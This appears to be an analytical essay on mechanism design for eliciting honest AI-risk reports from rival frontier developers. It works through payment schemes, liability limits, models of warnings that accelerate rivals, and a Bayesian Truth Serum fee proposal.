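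In principle, this removes the conflict between the alarmed leader and the untroubled one. But it has the same weaknesses as bets on rivals' reports, especially their dependence on what developers believe about one another. Miller and colleagues cite a result by Jehiel and others about schemes that must work whatever developers believe: in nearly all settings with shared losses and several continuous kinds of information, such a scheme can implement only a decision that ignores the reports.

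### Waiting to see the losses

*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) postpones the payments so that nobody has to infer the follower's benefit from the leader's claim. The developers first report their estimates, and the administrator makes the decision. Each developer then observes and reports its own payoff, and the administrator pays each one according to the payoffs the others reported.

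In the example with a known cost of 3, the leader would receive the follower's actual payoff, so its own payoff plus this payment would equal the pair's true total. If a leader with an estimate of 0 reports 4, that total is −3 when the follower's estimate is 0 and +1 when it is 4, an average of −1. An honest report gives the leader an average of 1/2, so it no longer gains by exaggerating. This works for independent estimates and for developers with several kinds of private information.

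A developer's report of its own payoff affects only what the others receive, so the developer has no reason to lie. It has no strong reason to tell the truth either, and a developer that wanted to hurt a rival could misreport without lowering its own payoff.

Mezzetti's scheme has other limits. Miller and colleagues note that it applies only to efficient decisions and that its budget balances only if everyone tells the truth. Companies may also have to stay committed to the payments for years before they know how a decision turned out. In an example from Kunimoto and Zhang's *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (2020), a two-stage scheme of this kind leads a buyer and a seller to report honestly and trade efficiently, but cannot guarantee that both are willing to take part.

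The scheme fails in a catastrophe because the most important payments fall due when nobody can make them. Suppose the leader's estimate is 4 and the follower's is 0, so without a delay each company's expected loss is 2. That could be a 1 percent chance of a disaster in which each loses 200. If the leader hides its estimate, there is no delay. If the disaster then happens, the leader loses 200 and must pay another 200 for the follower's loss.

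Hiding the estimate therefore costs the leader 4 on average, while the delay costs it 3, so it reports honestly. But a leader that has just lost 200 may be bankrupt, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court to enforce the debt. If the leader expects never to pay the debt, hiding the estimate costs it only 2, so it hides the estimate.

The other 99 percent of the time, there is no disaster, so the follower has no loss to report and the leader pays nothing for having hidden a serious warning. Delayed payments work better for frequent, limited losses that companies survive, such as service outages or security breaches. For a catastrophe, the leader would have to deposit the 200 before it released the model, even though it could save at most 3 by staying silent.

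## When money is limited or loses its value

The schemes described so far assume that a unit of money is always worth the same to a developer and that each developer can pay whatever it owes. Both assumptions can fail long before a catastrophe, and a company that cannot pay its debts after one is an extreme case.

### When money is worth more or less than 1

In the example with two developers and independent estimates, the AGV formula credits a developer with 5/3 for reporting "low", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "high". Suppose a unit of money is worth $m$ to the developer instead of 1, and its rival is honest. The table compares telling the truth with telling the most tempting lie, leaving out the rival's credit as before.

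| True estimate | Truthful report | Most tempting lie | Honest if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low (−3)** | $-1+\tfrac53m$ | "medium": $-2+2m$ | $m\le 3$ |
| **Medium (+1)** | $\tfrac23+2m$ | "high": $1+m$ | $m\ge\tfrac13$ |
| **High (+5)** | $5+m$ | "medium": $\tfrac{10}{3}+2m$ | $m\le\tfrac53$ |

Honesty is best for all three estimates only if $m$ lies between 1/3 and 5/3.

Below 1/3, the developer cares far more about the decision than about cash, as a company might if it thought winning the race was worth almost any price. If its estimate is medium, it reports "high" to get more delays, as it would without payments. Above 5/3, the developer is short of cash. If its estimate is high, it reports "medium" to save money, and accepts that there will be no delay if its rival's estimate is low. If both developers are this short of cash, there is never a delay when one estimate is high and the other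 is low, although there should be.

A leader that loses from every delay has the opposite temptations, because the formula pays it for accepting delays. If all estimates are equally likely, the leader in the opening example is honest only if $m$ is between 5/6 and 4/3. Outside that range, it hides a medium estimate to protect its lead if it cares too much about winning, or exaggerates a low one to collect the payment if it is too short of cash. The follower's range is narrower, from 3/4 to 9/8.

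A designer who knew $m$ could correct for it by dividing each developer's credit by that developer's $m$. The budget would still balance, because each credit would still cancel out. But $m$ is hard to observe. *Non-quasi-linear Agents in Quasi-linear Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Cole and colleagues, 2020) studies buyers for whom each extra unit of spending hurts more than the last. In a mechanism that is truthful when money has a constant value, such a buyer does best by reporting all its true values multiplied by a single factor. The designer therefore cannot tell from the reports whether a buyer wants something less or needs its money more.

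This also makes it unclear which decision is efficient. Babaioff and colleagues suggest measuring outcomes by what each participant would pay for them. By that measure, a developer with a high estimate and $m=2.5$ would pay only 2 for a delay, less than a rival's loss of 3. The pair would carry on because the developer in danger is short of cash.

Frontier developers differ in how much cash they have to spare. Anthropic told investors that it was profitable on an adjusted basis in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026). OpenAI had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the same quarter (GameBusiness.jp, *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引*, 2026). But a company that is losing money is not necessarily short of cash. OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue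 soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Its $m$ would rise if investors became less willing to fund it.

### What a fine of $1 billion can deter

Limits on payments matter most for the schemes that use correlated estimates, because those schemes need the largest payments. With three developers whose estimates are each right with probability $a$, a fine of at most $F$ on the lone dissenter can deter only gains up to

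$$F(2a-1)^2.$$

Suppose that a developer can never owe more than $1 billion for one report.

| Accuracy of each estimate | Largest gain that a $1 billion fine deters |
|---|---|
| **0.80** | $360 million |
| **0.60** | $40 million |
| **0.55** | $10 million |
| **0.51** | $400,000 |

These sums are small for the companies involved. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, or about $220 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's was running at about $50 billion a year, or nearly $140 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At an accuracy of 0.8, the largest gain the fine can deter is worth less than two days of Anthropic's revenue or three days of OpenAI's. At 0.6, it is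 worth a few hours of either company's revenue.

Revenue is not profit, and a delay would cost a developer only part of its sales. But if hiding a warning protected even 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue over six months, that would be about $405 million, more than the largest gain the fine would deter at an accuracy of 0.8.

The value of releasing a model earlier is harder to measure, but OpenAI's recent growth suggests the scale. Its revenue rose by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, to $10 billion, as demand grew for its newer models and its enterprise products (The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). That is about $3.3 billion more than in the previous quarter. If a delay postponed a rise of that size by three months, a fine would have to be about $9 billion to outweigh the lost revenue at an accuracy of 0.8, and about $83 billion at 0.6.

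In this example, no other balanced scheme can deter the same lies with a smaller maximum payment. Uncertainty about the payment rule does not remove the limit either. *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) starts from a scheme that leaves a surplus and replaces its payments with a published menu of balanced rules, one of which applies after the reports are in. Participants who assume that the worst rule for them will apply have the same incentives as before. But the more they know about how often each rule applies, the larger the payments have to be. In the paper's main construction, if the payments have a fixed cap, the imbalance returns towards the original surplus as that uncertainty disappears.

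If the cap on payments is zero, correlation can even do harm. *Eliciting Information from Opposing Factions* (2022) studies participants with conflicting interests and no payments. In this setting, the kind of correlation that makes bets on others' reports effective rules out any meaningful communication, so the only mechanisms that keep participants honest ignore their reports. However, the paper does not treat that kind of correlation as the natural case, and some communication is possible without it.

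### Limited liability

A company has *limited liability* when its owners can lose no more than they have invested. A designer can respect this limit by never imposing a larger loss. Whether the designer can still get honest reports then depends on the quality of the evidence.

Take the alarmed leader, which needs at least 1/2 for admitting its alarm, and the untroubled one, which will pose as alarmed for anything above 1/4. Suppose an outside evaluator's test gives the right answer with probability $q$, and a leader that claims to be alarmed receives a reward if the result is "dangerous" and pays a penalty $L$ if it is not. For some reward to satisfy both requirements, the leader must be able to lose at least

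$$L=\frac{2-3q}{4(2q-1)}.$$

If the test is right at least two thirds of the time, no penalty is necessary. At 60 percent, the leader must be able to lose 0.25, and at 51 percent, almost 5.9. The follower also needs money because it funds the reward, which is 1 at 60 percent and about 6.6 at 51 percent.

Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, derive a similar cut-off for a contract between a buyer and a producer who privately knows its costs. If the producer can bear losses above the cut-off, the buyer obtains the ideal outcome and leaves the producer no extra profit. If not, the buyer has to change the quantity it orders. The equivalent for developers would be giving up some of the delays that the evidence warrants. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (2026) finds a related result for markets with several buyers and sellers,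 where the smallest deficit that a scheme can guarantee falls to its level under unlimited liability only as the limit on liability grows without bound.

If the designer ignores the limit, developers may stop reporting honestly. Suppose again that three developers each lose 5 from a delay, that an authority orders a delay when at least two report "high", and that a lone dissenter pays a fine of 6. Estimates are right 80 percent of the time. If the developers have enough money to pay the fine, one with a high estimate expects to lose 4.2 if it reports honestly and 4.76 if it reports "low".

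Now suppose it has only 8 to lose. If it reports "low" and both rivals report "high", the delay and the fine should cost it 11, but it can pay only 8. This happens 52 percent of the time, so its expected loss from lying falls to 3.2, and it hides the warning. The rivals also receive less than they are owed under the rules, which changes their incentives.

### Risk aversion

Managers who fear bankruptcy might do the reverse. With the same 8 to lose, a developer that honestly reports a low estimate goes bankrupt if both rivals report "high", which happens 16 percent of the time. If it reports "high", it can lose at most 6. Managers who care above all about survival will therefore report "high" whatever their tests show. Weak finances can lead to silence or to false alarms, depending on whether bankruptcy would hurt the people who decide what to report.

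Milder risk aversion does not always make misreporting worthwhile. In the AGV example with values of −3, +1 and +5, honesty remains best however risk-averse a developer is. A developer with a high estimate, for instance, ends up with 4, 13/3 or 5 if it is honest. If it reports "medium", it gets 1/3, 5 or 6, which is both riskier and worse on average.

The fines on dissenters are harder for risk-averse developers to accept. An honest developer breaks even on them on average, but if it is risk-averse, it wants compensation for the chance of losing money. A scheme whose payments sum to zero cannot compensate every developer.

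There is no general theory of how to balance the budget under these conditions. In 2003, d'Aspremont and colleagues listed risk aversion and limited transferability among the issues that needed more work. They referred readers to a 1992 chapter in which d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet discussed payoffs that money cannot freely transfer. *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions* (2020) calls the assumption of quasi-linearity central to the theory of mechanisms with payments. It mentions studies of group choice that drop this assumption and arrive at dictatorship, where one participant decides for everyone.

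### Money after a catastrophe

Like the delayed payments in Mezzetti's scheme, a fine due after a catastrophe deters little, because by then nobody may be able to collect it or money may have lost its value. Suppose that by hiding a warning, a company creates a 1 percent chance of a limited accident, after which it can still pay, and a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe, after which it cannot. A fine of 150 would offset a gain of 3 if the company paid in both cases, but because it pays only after the accident, the fine has to be 300. If the warning concerns only the catastrophe, no fine is large enough to deter the company from hiding it.

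Tan accepts that nobody can enforce liability after an existential event but argues that the threat of liability still deters unsafe deployment beforehand. A developer cannot tell in advance whether a flaw will cause a limited disaster or an existential one, so liability for limited disasters also discourages it from risking existential ones. This is a good argument for flaws that could cause either. But all of the deterrence then has to come from liability for limited disasters, and in Tan's two-player model that liability must be at least twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, which a company might be unable to pay.

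Paying developers when they report avoids the problem of collection but doesn't fully solve the problem of value, because a developer's risk estimate can affect how much it values future money. Suppose a delay would cost the leader in the opening example some of this year's sales, while it would spend any payment over later years. If its estimate is high, it believes there is a 40 percent chance that money will be worthless by then, so it values each unit of payment at only 0.6. Under the AGV payments, a leader with a high estimate reports honestly only if it values each unit at 2/3 or more. It therefore reports "medium", and the most serious warning is lost.

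The designer could pay more for a report of "high", but this would also tempt a leader with a medium estimate to report "high", because that leader values money more. If a high estimate lowers the value of money by more than 60 percent compared with a medium one, no premium can keep both kinds of leader honest. This problem disappears if the leader can spend the payment at once on something it wants just as much, or if the sales it loses would also have come in later years, since the risk then reduces the value of the payment and the lost sales equally.

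Existential risk may also have a psychological effect. Tan cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who find that as this risk rises, people become more impatient and invest less in reducing it.

### Deposits, insurance and payment in kind

*Deposits* ensure that a company can pay, but they tie up money. At an accuracy of 0.6, deterring a gain of $405 million would take a deposit of about $10 billion from each developer, as much as OpenAI's revenue for a quarter. Anthropic also needs money for other commitments. Its latest filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing capacity, and it expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, EconoTimes reports.

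A deposit is also weak protection against a catastrophe, because the developer would forfeit it only when money had lost its value anyway. Suppose a leader deposits 200 and sees a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The deposit costs it 2 on average if it would otherwise have paid the 200 to shareholders to spend now, but nothing except any lost interest if it would have kept the money in reserve.

*Insurance* can protect developers that dislike risk, if somebody else is willing to bear it. Dughmi and Peres (2018, *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*) show how to convert a mechanism that is truthful for risk-neutral participants into one that is truthful for risk-averse ones, without knowing how risk-averse they are. A risk-neutral "bank", which can be the mechanism's operator, guarantees each honest participant its expected payoff. A participant that lies still bears some risk,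 because the bank insures the payoff implied by its report, not its actual payoff.

With a bank, each developer in the AGV example would end up with −8/9, 10/9 or 40/9 after a low, medium or high estimate, whatever its rival reported. The bank would break even on average but would have to add 14/9 when one estimate is low and the other high. A balanced scheme has no bank, so an outsider would have to provide one.

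Full insurance would also make the schemes that use correlated estimates ineffective. Whichever estimate an honest developer has, it breaks even on the fines on average. A bank that replaced the fines with their average under honest reporting would therefore pay and charge the developer nothing, and the developer could lie without penalty.

Better evidence is a more promising way to keep payments small. In *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022), participants can support their reports with evidence. If that evidence meets a certain condition, a designer who knows an upper limit on what is at stake can keep all payments within a fixed bound, and nobody pays anything in equilibrium. Developers would need to support their reports with test records that others could check, which is easier when a report rests on a logged experiment than on an engineer's private worry.

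Paying in *computing power* is no different from paying in cash as long as developers can buy as much of it as they want, because a dollar's worth is then worth a dollar to them. If computing power is scarce, it gives a developer that values winning far above cash a stronger incentive, but it also helps that developer build its next model sooner, so a safety scheme would be rewarding warnings by speeding up development.

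The authority could also restrict *market access* by making a lone dissenter wait before selling its next model. This would hurt a company that cares about winning even if it has no cash. However, the months the company loses are worth a different amount to its rivals, so the payments would no longer balance. The required penalty also depends on accuracy as before. If lying gains a developer a six-month head start, the delay has to be about 17 months at an accuracy of 0.8 and twelve and a half years at 0.6.

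## A safety warning that also reveals progress

The schemes so far assume that a report affects rivals only through the decision and the payments. But a warning about a dangerous capability also suggests that the developer has built a very capable model, and a rival that fears falling behind may speed up.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping defenders patch the affected systems. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) starts from this episode and asks why a developer would publish a warning that might spur a competitor, and when such warnings make everyone safer.

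### One developer, one rival

In Ding's model, a developer runs a safety evaluation that may produce verifiable evidence of a hazard. If it does, the developer can publish a warning or stay silent. It can't invent a hazard. The developer also knows whether its research is advanced. The warning doesn't mention this, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning suggests that the developer's research is advanced.

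A warning has three effects on the developer:

- It brings a benefit $b$, because defenders respond by making an accident less likely, and perhaps because somebody pays a subsidy for warnings.
- It has a cost, such as outside validation, which varies evenly between 0 and $C$. Only the developer knows this cost.
- If the rival accelerates in response, the developer loses $K_H$ if it is advanced and $K_L$ if it is not. An advanced developer loses more because it has a lead to protect.

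The rival sees only whether there was a warning, and then keeps to its planned pace or accelerates. The rival gains more from accelerating if the developer is advanced, because it can still catch up. But a confirmed hazard makes accelerating riskier for the rival, which would also suffer in an accident.

Suppose accelerating gains the rival 10 if the developer is advanced and nothing otherwise, and costs it 4 once a hazard is confirmed. After confirmation, the rival accelerates only if it thinks the chance that the developer is advanced is at least 40 percent, a threshold Ding calls $u$. Among developers with evidence of a hazard, the share $q$ that is advanced is 60 percent. Let $C=4$, $K_H=2$ and $K_L=1$.

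If the benefit of a warning is 1.4, the rival can't settle on either always or never accelerating after a warning. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of developer would warn equally often, 60 percent of warnings would come from advanced developers, and the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, an advanced developer would lose 2 to gain 1.4 and so would never warn. Every warning would then come from a developer that is not advanced, and accelerating would be a waste.

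In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after half of all warnings. An advanced developer expects to lose 1 from this acceleration, so it warns only if its cost is below 0.4, which happens 10 percent of the time. Other developers expect to lose 0.5 and warn if their cost is below 0.9, which happens 22.5 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 developers with evidence, 60 advanced ones and 90 others issue a warning. Since 40 percent of warnings come from advanced developers, the rival is indifferent between accelerating and not accelerating, and is willing to accelerate only half the time.

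In general, when $q$ exceeds $u$, the rival accelerates after a share $b/b^\dagger$ of warnings, where

$$b^\dagger=K_H+\frac{(1-q)\,u\,(K_H-K_L)}{q-u}=2+\frac{0.4\times0.4\times1}{0.2}=2.8.$$

If the benefit reached 2.8, the rival would accelerate every time. Ding's formulas for reporting assume that $b$ is less than $C-K_H$, which is 2 here, so some developers always find a warning not worth giving. If $q$ is at most $u$, a warning reveals too little about progress to make the rival accelerate at all.

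When the benefit is no more than $K_L$, complete silence is also an equilibrium. A rival that assumed the worst about any warning would always accelerate, so no developer would find it worthwhile to warn. Ding argues that this equilibrium is fragile because a developer who is not advanced has the most to gain from warning, and the rival should realize that. However, the argument relies on a demanding standard for what the rival should infer from an unexpected warning.

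### What a subsidy buys

A larger subsidy brings more warnings, but it also makes the rival accelerate after a larger share of them. If the rival didn't change its behaviour, the extra money would raise advanced developers' share of the warnings, making a warning a stronger sign of progress. The rival therefore accelerates more often, until enough advanced developers stop warning to bring their share back to 40 percent. Doubling the benefit doubles both the number of warnings and the chance of acceleration after each, so it quadruples the number of accelerations.

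Suppose defenders reduce the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points after a warning, and an accelerating rival raises it by 5. An accident would cost the developer 20, so without a subsidy a warning is worth $20\times0.03=0.6$ to it. The last column gives the average change in accident probability among developers with evidence of a hazard, relative to having no warnings.

| Subsidy | Total benefit | Rival accelerates after | Advanced developers that warn | Others that warn | Change in accident probability (points) |
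|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.60 | 21% of warnings | 4.3% | 9.6% | −0.124 |
| **0.24** | 0.84 | 30% | 6% | 13.5% | −0.135 |
| **0.80** | 1.40 | 50% | 10% | 22.5% | −0.075 |
| **1.36** | 1.96 | 70% | 14% | 31.5% | +0.105 |

A small subsidy helps because the developer ignores the harm an accident would do to others and so warns too rarely. The best subsidy here is 0.24. Once the total benefit exceeds 1.68, the rival accelerates after more than 60 percent of warnings, which adds more risk than the defenders' work removes.

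Without a subsidy, warnings always reduce accident risk in this model, because the developer's only reason to warn is that it expects fewer accidents, even after accounting for the rival's response. Ding points out that this result fails if the developer gains publicity or legal protection from the warning, or if the rival's acceleration endangers people whose losses the developer ignores. Both conditions seem likely for a frontier developer.

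An audit of published warnings would miss the harm, because in every row of the table the warnings are accurate and 40 percent of them come from advanced developers. If the cost of accelerating differs among rivals, the share from advanced developers rises slightly with the subsidy, but acceleration still becomes more common.

Some evidence suggests that developers react to news of progress. OpenAI began working on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, on 1 September 2026, after its researchers heard rumours that two other prize problems had been solved, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). It announced a solution a week later. But those rumours were about progress, not safety. Ding acknowledges that public records can't establish whether the Mythos warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also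 published benchmark results with its warning, so rivals did not have to infer the model's abilities from the hazard alone.

### When rivals doubt the warning

In Ding's model, the rival believes every warning about the hazard. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, considers rivals that suspect exaggeration. In its model, two competing labs each have a private early-warning system, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

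The model has two main results. The first is a "hysteresis trap", in which labs that fear losing their place in the race set their risk thresholds so high that even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. The second is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves.

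The more evidence a developer gives a rival to support a sincere warning, the more likely the rival is to believe it, but the evidence may also reveal how advanced the developer's AI is. In Ding's model, verification restrains the rival, because a confirmed hazard means it has more to lose by accelerating, but news of the developer's progress encourages it to accelerate.

### Earlier models of information and danger

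The idea that information can make a race more dangerous goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the paper's model, each team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The fewer precautions the winner takes, the more likely this AI is to cause a disaster.

For example, suppose two teams each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. By the formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. Teams that learn they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead.

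The ranking of the last two cases can reverse when rivalry is milder. If each team values the other's success half as much as its own and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when capabilities are private and 67 percent when they are public.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to this model, so the team with the higher score does not always win. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Otherwise, openness mainly leads competitors who learn they are far apart to compete less hard.

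Their historical cases show that a rival may react to claims it can't check. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, hoping the United States would give up the race, but the Americans built faster. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a regional race.

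News of progress can also discourage a rival. Ding notes that a rival would gain less from accelerating if the developer's lead were too large to overcome, so signs of progress would deter it. In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek finds that a firm wants to reveal a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival has not already revealed one. Frontier developers are probably close enough for Ding's assumption that the rival can still catch up to be more realistic, at least while they keep overtaking one another.

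Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy also makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. In Gan's model, labs slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings at once, because none can then get ahead. A single warning is very different, because rivals learn from it that one developer may be ahead but not what that developer has found.

Openness about who has stopped is a separate matter. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that may each want to stop if the other does. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may race until a disaster occurs. Faster news usually helps, but when the firms only partly trust each other, speeding it up can at first make things worse, because each prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

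### Reporting in confidence

A developer could avoid alerting its rival by reporting only to defenders. In the example with a benefit of 1.4, if a confidential channel reached all the defenders and never leaked, both kinds of developer would report 35 percent of the time. The rival would never accelerate, and the average accident probability would fall by 1.05 points instead of 0.075.

A confidential channel probably reaches fewer defenders. Suppose a confidential report therefore reduces accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, and is worth 1.2 to the developer instead of 1.4. If both channels are open, an advanced developer gives up 0.2 by choosing the confidential one. It will do so if the rival accelerates after more than 10 percent of public warnings, because acceleration lowers its payoff by 2.

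The rival therefore accelerates after only 10 percent of public warnings, down from 50 percent. Advanced developers now report 30 percent of the time, and about half of their reports are confidential. Other developers report 32.5 percent of the time, always in public. The accident probability falls by 0.73 percentage points, nearly ten times as much as with public warnings alone. In Ding's own numerical example, the gain is more than sixfold.

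Compulsory publication would have the opposite effect. If every developer had to publish its evidence, 60 percent of warnings would come from advanced developers, and the rival would accelerate after every warning. Each warning would then raise the accident probability by 2 percentage points, while a compulsory confidential report with full reach would lower it by 3.

A payment scheme that makes every developer honest has the same problem. Under voluntary reporting, some advanced developers stay silent, so the rival is unsure what a warning means. When every developer reports truthfully, a leaked report is a better guide to progress, so secrecy becomes more important as the scheme gets better at eliciting the truth.

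### Paying for the leak

The alternative is to compensate developers for what their reports reveal. In Ding's model, the only obstacle to this is cost. A scheme would have to offer a benefit of 6 to obtain every finding publicly, enough to cover the highest reporting cost of 4 and an advanced developer's loss of 2. If the reports were confidential, a benefit of 4 would be enough.

Compensation is harder under the AGV mechanism because nobody can verify developers' claims. The developer in Ding's model can hide a hazard but can't make one up, so a subsidy can't lead it to give a false warning. Under AGV, any extra payment for reporting "high" also tempts developers with lower estimates to report "high".

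In the earlier example, two developers have independent estimates, and a delay is worth −3, +1 or +5 to each, depending on its estimate. A developer with a high estimate gains 2/3 by reporting "high" instead of "medium". Suppose, however, that its rival speeds up research whenever it learns of a "high" report, and that this reduces the reporting developer's payoff by 2 if that developer is advanced and by 1 if it is not. A joint delay doesn't prevent this, because it postpones a release but not the research behind the next model. Both losses exceed the gain of 2/3, so both kinds of developer hide a high estimate.

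The designer can add a premium for reporting "high", paid by the rival so that the budget still balances. The premium must be at least 4/3 to persuade an advanced developer with a high estimate to report it, and at most 5/3 to keep a non-advanced developer with a medium estimate from exaggerating. But if acceleration cost an advanced developer 3, as in Ding's numerical example, the premium would have to be at least 7/3, so no single premium could keep every developer honest.

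### What the decision gives away

The transfers in the AGV example reveal the reports even if the reports themselves are sealed. An administrator could make the reports harder to infer from the transfers by settling many payments in one annual sum, but the decision would still be visible. A developer that reported "low" and is told to delay knows that its rival reported "high", because only that report could have caused the delay.

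The decision also gives developers a new reason to misreport. A developer that reports "high" always gets a delay, so it learns nothing about its rival, while one that reports "low" finds out whether its rival has a high estimate. A developer might therefore understate its own risk to learn how advanced its rival is.

The administrator could make a delay less revealing by also ordering some unnecessary ones, but these would be expensive. When a developer that reported "low" sees a delay, it is certain that its rival reported "high". To reduce that certainty to even odds, the administrator would have to order a delay in half of the cases where the rival had not reported "high". When the first developer's estimate is low, the unnecessary delays would cost the pair 4/3 on average, twice what the genuine delays are worth to them.

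In a larger group, the decision reveals less about each developer's report. If three developers delay when at least two report "high", one that reported "high" and sees a delay learns only that at least one rival agreed. But the fine on the lone dissenter removes much of this privacy. A developer that pays the fine knows that both rivals disagreed with it, one that receives a share knows that its rivals disagreed with each other, and one that neither pays nor receives knows that all three agreed. Each developer therefore learns how many reported "high", though it may not learn which rival reported what. Schemes that use correlation have to compare reports in this way, so their payments reveal some of the reported information unless the administrator delays or pools them.

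## A government fee set from developers' and experts' own estimates

Several of the schemes described so far would work better with an outside party to hold the reports and fund the payments. In 2024 Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI liability and insurance, proposed giving this role to the government. Trout argues that nobody can collect damages from a developer after a disaster that bankrupts it or ends civilisation, and that private insurers could not cover such a disaster either. The government would therefore insure developers against the largest losses and charge each a compulsory fee in advance, based on the risk its models pose.

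To estimate that risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers. It would reward their answers using *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring method meant to encourage honesty even when nobody can check the answers. Trout expects this to cost less than an investigation by the government alone, and to let developers share what their evidence implies without revealing secrets such as model weights.

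The fees would help fund safety research through quadratic financing, which favours projects with many backers. Under the standard formula, a project that receives $1 million from each of four developers would get $16 million in total, while one that receives $4 million from a single developer would get only $4 million in total.

Trout also publicly asked for help from someone with graduate-level training in mechanism design. The job might take only 40 hours if a suitable mechanism already existed, but Trout doubted that one did.

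### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec published Bayesian Truth Serum in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the other respondents will answer. If respondent $i$ gives answer $k$, its score is

$$u_i=\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\alpha\sum_m \bar x_m\ln\frac{y_{i,m}}{\bar x_m}.$$

Here $\bar x_m$ is the share of respondents who give answer $m$, $y_{i,m}$ is the share that $i$ predicted, and $\bar y_m$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The second part rewards an accurate prediction, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

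The method works because a developer with a high estimate expects more "high" answers than a developer with a low estimate does. The developer with the high estimate therefore expects the group as a whole to underestimate how common "high" answers will be.

Suppose a shared hazard has a 10 percent chance of being high and each respondent's estimate is right 80 percent of the time. A respondent with a high estimate predicts that 38 percent of the others will answer "high", and one with a low estimate predicts 22 percent. In a large group, the actual share who answer "high" is 80 percent if the hazard is high and 20 percent if it is low. The table gives the first part of the score.

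| Answer | Score if the hazard is high | Score if the hazard is low | Average expected after a high estimate | Average expected after a low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"High"** | +0.85 | −0.19 | **+0.13** | −0.17 |
| **"Low"** | −1.17 | +0.07 | −0.31 | **+0.04** |

Respondents do better by reporting honestly, whichever of the two estimates they hold. Unlike the designer of a fine on the lone dissenter, the organiser doesn't need to know the prior, because the respondents' predictions supply that information.

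The scores sum to zero when $\alpha=1$. The first part of the score averages $\sum_m\bar x_m\ln(\bar x_m/\bar y_m)$ over all respondents. The second part averages $-\alpha$ times the same sum, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms. With a smaller $\alpha$, the organiser has to add money.

### How many respondents it takes

The Bayesian truth serum guarantees honesty only when there are enough respondents, and how many are enough depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three respondents in which someone with a high estimate expects a score of −0.45 for an honest answer and +0.30 for a false one.

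The formula for finite groups leaves some respondents out of each comparison, so the scores no longer sum exactly to zero. The example with a 10 percent prior needs at least 12 respondents under this formula, because in a smaller group a respondent with a low estimate does better by answering "high". Only six companies signed the White House accord in September, so a survey of developers would need outside experts to reach that size.

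Witkowski and Parkes also designed a version for questions with two possible answers that works with three or more respondents. To score respondent 1, the organiser moves respondent 2's prediction up if respondent 1 answered "high", or down by the same amount if respondent 1 answered "low", and then scores the adjusted prediction against respondent 3's answer. If respondent 1 really has a high estimate, that is evidence respondent 2 did not have, so moving the prediction up brings it closer to what respondent 1 believes.

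This version pays each respondent between 0 and 2 units, so someone has to fund it. With four or more respondents, the organiser can balance the budget by leaving one out at random and having that respondent keep any surplus or cover any deficit.

Both versions assume that respondents share a prior and differ only in their evidence. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that real respondents often have very different priors, and experts on AI catastrophe certainly do. An expert may think that catastrophe is likely but that colleagues overestimate how many people agree. That expert expects "high" to be less common than predicted, and so does better by answering "low".

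### Developers want a low fee

The theory behind the serum also assumes that respondents care only about their scores, but a developer's answer can affect the fee it pays. Trout offers two responses to this conflict of interest. The first is to pay larger rewards for honesty.

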